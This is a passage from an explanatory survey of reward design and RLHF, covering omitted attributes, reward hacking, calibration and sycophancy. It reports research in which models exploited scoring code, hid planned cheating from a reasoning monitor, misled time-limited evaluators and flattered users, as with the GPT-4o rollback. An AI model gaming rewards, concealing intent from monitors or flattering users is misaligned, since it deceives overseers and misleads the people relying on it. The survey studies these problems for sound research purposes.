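*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) proposes a method for finding the weights before any system has acted. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, agree on a short list of measurable attributes and a plausible range for each. The method then generates hypothetical outcomes by drawing random values from these ranges, collects judgments about which of two outcomes is better, and fits the weights to those judgments. For lockdown policy, one comparison might be between fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and more cases under a looser one.

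One test ranked 500 simulated runs by the learned reward and by a known true reward, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure. On an insulin task whose true reward put health first, a reward that a language model wrote directly from a realistic description reached a correlation of 0.27. The new method, which learns the reward from comparisons, reached 0.85 when another model answered the comparisons from the same description. It did worse than direct writing on one of the traffic rewards.

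No people answered the comparisons in these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to judge imaginary outcomes, some of them physically impossible. The measure can also mislead a designer whenever people's stated preferences don't match what they believe.

### What happens to an attribute the score leaves out

An attribute with the wrong weight still has some influence on the score, but an omitted attribute has none, so a system that optimises the score may sacrifice that attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derived conditions under which this must lead to a bad outcome.

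In one model, people care about n attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so giving up some of one attribute frees resources for more of another. The designer can include only some of these attributes in the score. The system then changes the world step by step until its score is as high as the resources allow.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The score includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values, one possible path looks like this:

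| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the score and the true utility rise together, because revenue and engagement start low and a small increase in them outweighs what is lost to get it. Then the score keeps rising while utility falls below its starting level. A designer who checked the system only halfway through would conclude that the score worked.

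Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible value. Their main theorem adds the condition, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it uses. Then, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually brings people down to that level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. Choosing better attributes to score doesn't prevent this as long as one such attribute is missing.

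The theorem is about unlimited optimisation, but real training stops at some point. Attributes also don't always compete, since a more accurate medical answer may be safer too. The theorem therefore can't predict how much damage a given score will do, though it does explain why early improvement is weak evidence that a score is safe to optimise further. Binary grading has the same problem because it leaves out the harm done by a wrong answer.

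Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every attribute missing from the score exactly as it was. Any gain in the score is then a real gain, provided the score values the other attributes correctly, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of the missing attributes. The second is for people to keep updating the score so that it contains whatever matters most at the time. This works if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change the score.

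The second remedy resembles trial and error, but the designer changes the score because something in the world has become scarce or harmful. Many of Booth and colleagues' participants were instead looking for numbers that made an algorithm learn faster.

### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high score by exploiting the difference between the score and what the designer wanted. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly blames the system, which has correctly optimised a flawed score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a pair of rewards unhackable if changing a policy to increase one reward never decreases the other. They show that this standard is very demanding, and that simplifications of a reward that seem natural often fail it.

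In an early systematic test, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game, and trained neural networks of very different sizes on them. Five of the flawed rewards led to worse true performance. In four of those cases, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

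In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 21 cars would average 25 metres per second if one of them merged. If that car stops instead and the other 20 travel at 30, the average rises to 28.6, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

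Wrong weights alone did harm in only one of four cases, while measuring the wrong thing, or measuring it in too few places, did harm in four of five. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but the pattern fits the theorem about missing attributes. The flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, but a designer can't rely on such a correlation, because training may find the behaviours for which it fails. Greater ability did not always do harm. In the Atari game, larger networks generally scored higher on both a flawed reward and the true one.

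These networks were tiny by today's standards and had no concept of what their designers wanted, whereas today's language models often have one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. A likely reason is that o3 could see the scoring program in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

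A model can therefore understand what its designer intended and still not act on it. This fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3's behaviour came to depend more on what graders supposedly wanted as reinforcement learning continued. Broken tests make such exploits easier, and reward models learned from ratings also have errors that can be exploited.

Adding a penalty to stop cheating can lead a model to hide it instead. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, used a second model to read the written reasoning of a model in training and penalised it for planning to cheat. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The penalty was meant to reduce cheating, but it applied to visible plans to cheat, which are easier to remove.

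### Rubrics as scores for language

For language, the closest equivalent to a measurement in kilometres is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known large example. For it, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for judging a model's next reply in 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An AI grader decides which criteria a reply meets, adds up the points and divides by the largest total a reply could earn.

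Setting scores by hand lets the points vary with the conversation. A physician can take off 10 points for a dangerous dose and 2 for an unexplained abbreviation, while a flat penalty would take off the same amount for both. Physicians also know which omissions matter, so they can add points when the system asks about pregnancy before recommending a drug.

But adding up the points lets good qualities make up for dangerous ones. Suppose a rubric has 30 positive points available. A long reply earns 26 of them but recommends a dangerous dose and loses 10, for a score of 16/30, or 53%. In a cautious reply, the system says it doesn't know the safe dose and tells the person whom to call. That reply earns 14 points, or 47%. The long reply scores higher, although most patients would be better off with the cautious one. Since no criterion can deduct more than 10 points, the physician can't specify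 that one mistake should outweigh everything else in the reply.

This matters more when a rubric becomes a training reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write rubrics for questions in medicine and science, then trained a small model on the resulting scores. At best, it scored more than a quarter higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's single overall rating. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score worked better than adding up fixed weights, perhaps because the judge can notice when one failure ruins a reply. But the designer then no longer knows exactly what the weights are.

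Training also exposes gaps in rubrics. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues found that their model learned to open with flattery and praise its own answers. They wrote another rubric to penalise this and trained the model again, much as the car designers had adjusted their weights. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues added criteria during training as the model's answers changed. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, except that a language model writes the new criteria, so the remedy works only if that model detects what has gone wrong.

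### Treating the written score as evidence

Designers could also have the system treat the score as evidence of what they wanted, rather than taking it literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach and assumes that the score is reliable mainly for the situations the designer had in mind.

In one example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects only dirt paths and grass, so she writes a score that rewards reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which the score doesn't penalize. If the robot follows the score literally, it drives straight in.

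The alternative has four steps.

1. Alice writes a score that produces good behaviour in her test environment, which has no lava.
2. The robot works out how it would behave there if it followed her score. Call the resulting totals, such as the number of grass squares crossed, φ.
3. It considers many sets of weights w that Alice might have intended. It assumes that she was more likely to write a score if the resulting behaviour was good by her intended weights, so the probability of her writing this one is proportional to exp(β w·φ). Here w·φ is the value of the behaviour under w, and β is how competent the robot takes her to be.
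4. It uses Bayes' rule to turn this around. The probability that Alice intended w becomes proportional to P(w) exp(β w·φ)/Z(w), where P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every score she could have written, so that w gets no credit for making all behaviour look good.

The test environment had no lava, so φ contains no lava squares. Changing the weight on lava therefore changes only P(w) in the formula. The robot learns a lot about grass from Alice's score but nothing about lava.

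Being uncertain about the weight on lava isn't enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the short route takes 4 steps and crosses 2 lava squares, and the detour takes 8 steps. If the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, the short route is worth −24, −4 or 16, which averages −4. The detour is always worth −8. A robot that maximises the average therefore takes the short route, while one that avoids the worst case takes the detour. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with cautious planning. In their simulations, the combination did substantially better than taking the score literally.

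The same reasoning applies to a penalty for wrong answers. If a designer chose −0.25 while thinking about trivia, we can infer little from that number about how bad they would consider a wrong drug dose.

Booth and colleagues' study gives the approach some support, because it shows that people write scores that fit some situations and fail in others. In the study, 83% of participants wrote a reward that worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote one that also worked when the two were in opposite corners. However, the formula assumes that a designer's mistakes are roughly random and are rarer the worse their consequences. Forgetting that rewards accumulate is a systematic mistake, and a robot that didn't account for it would draw the wrong conclusion from the score.

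The robot also has to know which situations the designer considered, and its list of possible intentions has to include the right one. Calculating Z exactly means solving a planning problem for every score the designer might have written, so the researchers approximate it. A cautious robot may also refuse to cross a harmless wooden bridge because it has never seen one. A language model meets new situations all the time and would be useless if it treated each one as dangerous.

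Some of these problems become easier if the designer supplies more evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate score for each environment, then infers the common intention behind them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for environments that are likely to expose a flaw in the current draft. With simulated designers, this worked better than choosing environments at random or by how hard they looked. For example, a nearly empty road with two other cars made the self-driving car crash.

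Assistance games make this exchange continuous. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In the game, a person and a machine share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, and only the person knows what that is. The machine can learn from instructions, corrections and ordinary behaviour, and it has a reason to ask when the answer is worth the interruption. It may also have a reason to let the person switch it off, because the person's wish to do so is evidence that its plan is bad.

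These games are hard to solve, and for years researchers worked mostly on small examples. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. In a study with real players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

A house in Minecraft is still much easier to specify than a good answer to an open-ended question. An assistance game also needs a model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. If that model assumes that people check an answer before approving it, the machine will treat each approval of a fluent falsehood as evidence that the person wanted that answer. Observing more people would then make the machine more confident without correcting the error.

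## Learning the scores from human ratings

Developers of chat assistants avoid some of the difficulty of writing a score by learning it from people's choices. A rater who couldn't write a formula for a good reply can usually say which of two replies is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a small number of choices may be enough. They taught a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 comparisons of short video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. InstructGPT's developers later used the same approach for language, and it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

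### From choices to a trained model

The developer starts by generating two or more replies to each of many prompts and asking raters which they prefer. The next step is to fit a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r, for each reply. The fit relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

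P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If replies A and B have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, the prediction rises to 95%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. Fitting adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the comparisons. A comparison adds a lot to this average when the reward model scored the rejected reply much higher than the chosen one.

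The developer then trains the language model to write replies with high rewards, while keeping it close to its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over replies the trained model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each reply has become since the start. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates.

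Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO fits the language model directly to the raters' choices, without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, where a reply's reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the reply's probability.

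### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Suppose someone asks when a small bridge opened, and the model is equally likely to give either of two replies. One gives the wrong year confidently, and the other gives the right year with a note of uncertainty. Raters who don't look up the answer prefer the confident wrong reply 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41, in favour of the wrong reply.

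The optimal model under the objective above gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of the confident wrong reply by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, a common setting, this is 1.5^10, or about 58. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they become 58 to 1, so the model gives the confident wrong reply about 98% of the time.

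The table gives the result for other preferences and penalties, always starting from an even split:

| Raters who prefer the confident wrong reply | Model gives it, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, but a weaker penalty turns a mild majority into a near certainty, and the 40% who preferred the correct reply have almost no influence. The result also depends on how often the model gave each reply initially. A model that started out giving the confident wrong reply only 1% of the time would end up giving it 37% of the time.

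These figures are only illustrative, because real training usually stops short of this optimum and a reward model estimates the gap from other questions instead of polling raters on this one. If 60% of raters preferred the correct reply instead, the same training would make the model correct 98% of the time, so the example is worrying only if raters favour confident errors.

### Whether raters favour confident wording

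Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four comparison datasets that the developers of a public reward model had used. They found no sign of the preference they had expected for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", which appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones. Raters did slightly dislike hedges, which appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones.

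This is a much weaker preference than 60 to 40. If "9% less often" means 91 choices for every 100, about 52% of raters preferred the plain text. With β = 0.1, that preference would still shift an even split to 72% plain text. If the 9% means nine percentage points, the result is 86%. The researchers did not compare confident wrong answers with hedged right ones, and raters may have disliked some of the hedged texts for the good reason that they were less informative.

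The reward model seems to have learned a much harsher rule against hedging than its raters followed. When Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged implies that raters would choose the plain opening 99.7% of the time. We can't compare this figure directly with the raters' choices, because the test replies were fragments such as "I think it's", without an answer.

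An answer can sound certain even when it includes no claim of certainty. In a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with 25 people in the United States, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A reward that removes hedges can therefore make people trust wrong answers more, even if it doesn't add claims of certainty.

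The damage also lasted. In another version of the game, five of the first 20 answers were emphatic but wrong, and the remaining 30 used confident language correctly. Participants made the right choice in 86% of those 30 rounds. Another group, who saw five hedged answers that were right, recovered to 98%.

Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo studied errors more directly in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They varied how assertive a model's replies were and asked annotators to mark the mistakes. Annotators tended to miss more factual errors in assertive replies. This supports the mechanism behind the example, although it doesn't establish 60% as a typical rate.

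Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a cleaner test of reward models in which they changed only a stated confidence score. They attached a random score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a reply and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether raters had chosen or rejected the original reply. Explicit confidence scores are rare in reward models' training data, so this is partly a test of how the models handle unfamiliar text.

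The effect on trained models was less consistent. Leng and colleagues report that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their results for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell in 9 of 12 combinations of test and prompting style. For Mistral-7B, the changes were mostly small and went in both directions.

Some of the improvement in calibration is misleading. On a set of school mathematics problems, RLHF raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 74% when it reasoned step by step, and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, the model's average stated confidence was about 98% before training and nearly 100% afterwards, so its calibration improved only because it got more answers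 right.

Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so that the reward model could reward high scores. For Llama3-8B, this led to higher calibration error than ordinary RLHF in 9 of the 12 combinations. This is fairly good evidence that the reward model's bias carries over to the trained model when the rated responses include confidence scores.

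To correct the bias, they trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on rejected ones. On the mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error by 6.4 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with an uncorrected reward model. The method needs no answer key because it uses the raters' choice as a sign of correctness, so if raters chose a confident wrong reply, the reward model learns to prefer high confidence in it.

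### Wrong answers that become more convincing

The bridge example assumes that the raters' error rate stays fixed while the model learns. In practice the model's replies change, and training may favour the wrong answers that raters find hardest to detect.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues gave human evaluators between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each of a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long passages. After RLHF, evaluators approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and by 18 on the programs.

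Nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. On the passages, it learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make wrong arguments more coherent. On the programming problems, it wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

This is stronger evidence than a study of wording, because the researchers knew which answers were correct and could measure the evaluators' mistakes directly. The evaluators had limited time, and would presumably have caught more errors with an hour and good tools. But commercial raters also work under time pressure, so the conditions weren't especially unfair to RLHF.

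### Calibration across post-training stages

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the model's calibration error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after. The comparison covers one old model and doesn't separate the steps of post-training, so we can't tell from it whether human ratings caused the increase.

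Researchers can separate the steps in open models whose developers publish a checkpoint from each stage. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, did this for Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, using 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer confident if the model gave its words an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
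|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% of questions | 63 questions | 4% |
| After example replies | 13.3% | 258 | 8% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 621 | 12% |
| After rewards from automatic checks | 24.6% | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors increased almost fourteenfold, but confident correct answers also nearly quadrupled, so the first figure alone makes the change look worse than it was. The last column is more informative. Of the answers a model gives with at least 95% confidence, no more than about 5% should be wrong. The pretrained model met this standard and the final one did not.

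Preference training caused only part of the change. The largest proportional increase came when developers trained the model on example replies, before it had learned from any comparisons. The last stage used automatic checks of correctness instead of ratings, and confident errors still rose by 37%. Rewarding confident-sounding text is therefore only one way post-training can produce overconfidence.

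The exact figures may be unreliable, because Huang and colleagues give three different counts of confident errors (63, 97 and 186) for the same pretrained Mistral model in different tables. One table shows the model's accuracy falling after post-training, and another shows it rising on both datasets. Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the extra confident errors to changes in the models' weights rather than to the chat format, but when they removed that format, only 51% of the increase remained for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and 15% for Llama.

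Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a change in the same direction using a different measure. Moon compared checkpoints from before and after preference training in four open model families, using 500 multiple-choice questions. The average probability the models assigned to their chosen answer, minus their accuracy, rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. All four families showed an increase, although two share nearly the same training recipe.

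Moon also found that most of this was easy to undo. Temperature scaling divides a model's log-odds by a single constant, fitted on questions with known answers. After this correction, each model family's calibration error differed by at most 0.015 between the two stages. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well before and after preference training. Moon notes that Kadavath and colleagues got a similar result in 2022, when an RLHF model looked badly calibrated until they adjusted its temperature.

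The bridge example shows why this can work. Training multiplied the odds by 1.5^10, so dividing the log-odds by 10 brings the odds back to 1.5 to 1 and lowers the probability from 98% to 60%. But the correction only changes the probability that a developer reads from the model. It doesn't put a hedge back into the reply or change which reply is more likely. A developer could use the corrected probability to decide when the model should answer, but it doesn't help a user who reads only the text.

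Other studies found that later training could restore calibration, or improve it for some purposes:

- *Know When You're Wrong* gives the clearest case of recovery. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. Training on example answers and self-evaluations brought its calibration error down to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data did not solve the problem, although reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the model more accurate. The training data covered the same seven benchmarks as the tests, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar questions.
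- Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained one Qwen2.5-7B model in several ways on the same mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks made its confidence before reasoning worse than useless, since it tended to be more confident about problems that it went on to fail. Its confidence after reasoning became more useful. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of its attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter hardly helped the original model. Two of the four tests had only 30 problems each.
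- *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) examines a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's judgement of its own attempts. The teacher has seen helpful information that the student won't have in use, so the student learns to be too confident. Replacing its stated confidence with the rate at which its own attempts succeed reduced the problem.

Post-training does not seem to destroy a model's information about its own uncertainty. Huang and colleagues found that even after ten rounds of DPO, a simple classifier reading a model's middle layers could still separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones fairly well. The training had done little to reward the model for expressing this information.

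### Over-optimisation

Even a fairly accurate reward model has errors, and longer training gives a language model more opportunity to exploit them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how performance rises and then falls as training continues. Paying people to judge every checkpoint would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

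Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. When a developer generates n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score follows

gold score = d(a − b·d)

and under reinforcement learning it follows

gold score = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a describes how much the optimisation helps at first and b how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting level at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. At d = 5, the optimisation has gained nothing, although the proxy score may still be rising.

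Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed the decline. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early, and did not give a better gold score for the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues' curves don't directly show what people would think, because the gold score is itself produced by a reward model. If people and the gold model both score confident errors too highly, the gold score rises along with the proxy score.

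In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained several reward models and trusted a reply's score only as far as the models agreed. Combined with a small KL penalty, this prevented overoptimization in their experiments. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein, Chirag Nagpal and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the problem without eliminating it, because all the reward models could make the same mistake. For example, if the raters behind every model dislike hedging, the average of the models' scores will still penalize hedged replies.

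*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, describes a case in which the KL penalty fails badly. Suppose one in a million of the original model's replies is worthless but mistakenly gets a reward of 1,000. A model trained to give such replies 1% of the time gains 10 in average reward, while its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.08. The penalty hardly discourages this because the model behaves normally the other 99% of the time. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have such extreme errors, so this is a warning about what could happen.

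DPO can over-optimise too, although it has no separate reward model. Huang and colleagues point out that its loss always falls as the gap between a chosen and a rejected reply widens. In the bridge example, the choices of the 40% of raters who disagree would keep the gap at ln 1.5. But most comparisons have only one rater, so the training data contain no opposing choice for that pair, and only the influence of other pairs or the end of training limits the gap.

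They tested this by running DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same data. After one pass, the model answered 47.6% of the factual questions correctly and made 1,630 confident errors. After eight passes, accuracy had fallen to 43.8% and confident errors had risen to 2,409. Limiting the gap, with a lower limit where the starting model was less certain, kept accuracy at 47.6% and confident errors at 1,559. After one pass, though, the limit prevented only 39 errors. The limit seems to protect mainly against training for too long, and it wouldn't correct a bias that the raters already had.

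### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o rollback

Raters may also favour replies that agree with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters would choose. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 scored a well-written endorsement of a user's misconception above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction was also well written and helpful, it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

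In their results, some forms of sycophancy were present before reinforcement learning, and optimising for the reward model increased some forms and reduced others. This doesn't support the simple view that RLHF creates sycophancy. A reward can push a model in several directions at once, so a small change in the balance can have a large effect.

OpenAI discovered this after it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model was flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first changed the model's instructions, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

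The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, including the use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of this reward, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy it caused.

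A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to give either reply, the best model is honest 95% of the time. Now add a second reward, based on clicks, that scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. The flattering reply's total is now 0.2 higher, and the best model flatters 88% of the time. Inspecting the main reward alone would not reveal the problem, because that reward has not changed.

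OpenAI's checks before the release mostly used similar evidence. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update anyway. The testers were right, and OpenAI later called the decision a mistake. If users' approval helps to train a model, their approval in a trial is weak evidence that the training worked.

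OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, such as hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when its metrics looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early. It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI later changed the training reward as well. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored replies for sycophancy and used those scores as a reward. It reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Independent results would be more convincing, because OpenAI ran this test itself on behaviour it had trained against. The new reward also depends on the grader distinguishing sycophancy from justified agreement, which is difficult when the grader can't determine whether the user is right.

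## Why learning to predict text produces plausible errors

A language model makes confident mistakes before any rater has seen its replies. The pretraining loss rewards it for predicting its training text, whether true or false, and Kalai and colleagues point out that this text has no labels showing which statements are true.

### What the loss rewards when the model doesn't know

Suppose a training sentence begins "Mia Holdner was born on", and the model has never come across her birthday. The sentence will continue with one of 365 dates. The average loss depends on how the model spreads its probability:

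| Model's prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| All 365 dates equally likely | 5.90 |
| 90% on one date, the rest spread evenly | 8.18 |
| 90% on "a date I don't know", the rest spread evenly | 8.20 |

If a model has no evidence about a person's birthday, it gets the lowest average loss by assigning equal probability to all 365 dates. This prediction also represents the model's uncertainty accurately. But when the model writes a sentence stating the birthday, it picks one date. The reader sees that date without the probabilities, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

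When a writer knew a date and stated it, a model that predicts an admission of ignorance scores badly. The model therefore learns to say "I don't know" about as often as writers do, which has little to do with how often it lacks the answer. Adding more of these admissions to the training text is not enough to fix this, because the results of Kalai and colleagues hold even if the text contains many of them and no errors.

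### Writing valid text is harder than recognising it

Kalai and colleagues compare generating a response with the simpler task of judging whether a given response is valid. In a test of the simpler task, half the responses are valid and are drawn as often as they occur in the training source. The other half are plausible but wrong and are picked uniformly at random.

Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible wrong responses to a question, we count the model as accepting a response when it gives that response a probability above 1/E, and as rejecting it otherwise. For a birthday, E is 364. The theorem states that, for any model and any error-free training source,

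generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

- Generation error is the probability that a response the model writes is wrong.
- Classification error is the share of the test on which the model accepts a wrong response or rejects a valid one.
- V is the number of valid responses. For a birthday it is 2, because the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid, so V/E is about 0.5 percentage points. If the numbers vary between questions, the theorem uses the largest V and the smallest E.
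- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes a response from above the 1/E cut-off and how often the training source contains one.

The proof deals separately with responses above and below the cut-off. The model mistakenly accepts any wrong response above the cut-off. The E wrong responses share half of the test evenly, so each makes up 1/(2E) of it. But the model writes a wrong response above the cut-off with a probability greater than 1/E, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

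Below the cut-off, the mistakes are valid responses that the model rejects. Valid responses make up only half of the test, so doubling this part of the classification error gives the share of the training source that lies below the cut-off. The model must write responses from below the cut-off equally often, to within δ. At most V of these responses are valid, and each has a probability of no more than 1/E, so they make up at most V/E of what the model writes, and the rest must be wrong. Adding the parts above and below the cut-off gives the theorem.

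Three models that know nothing about Mia's birthday show how the terms work. Assume that the training source always gives her date.

| Model's response | Classification error | δ | Lower bound on generation error | Actual generation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, equally often | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |
| Always the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | None | 100% |

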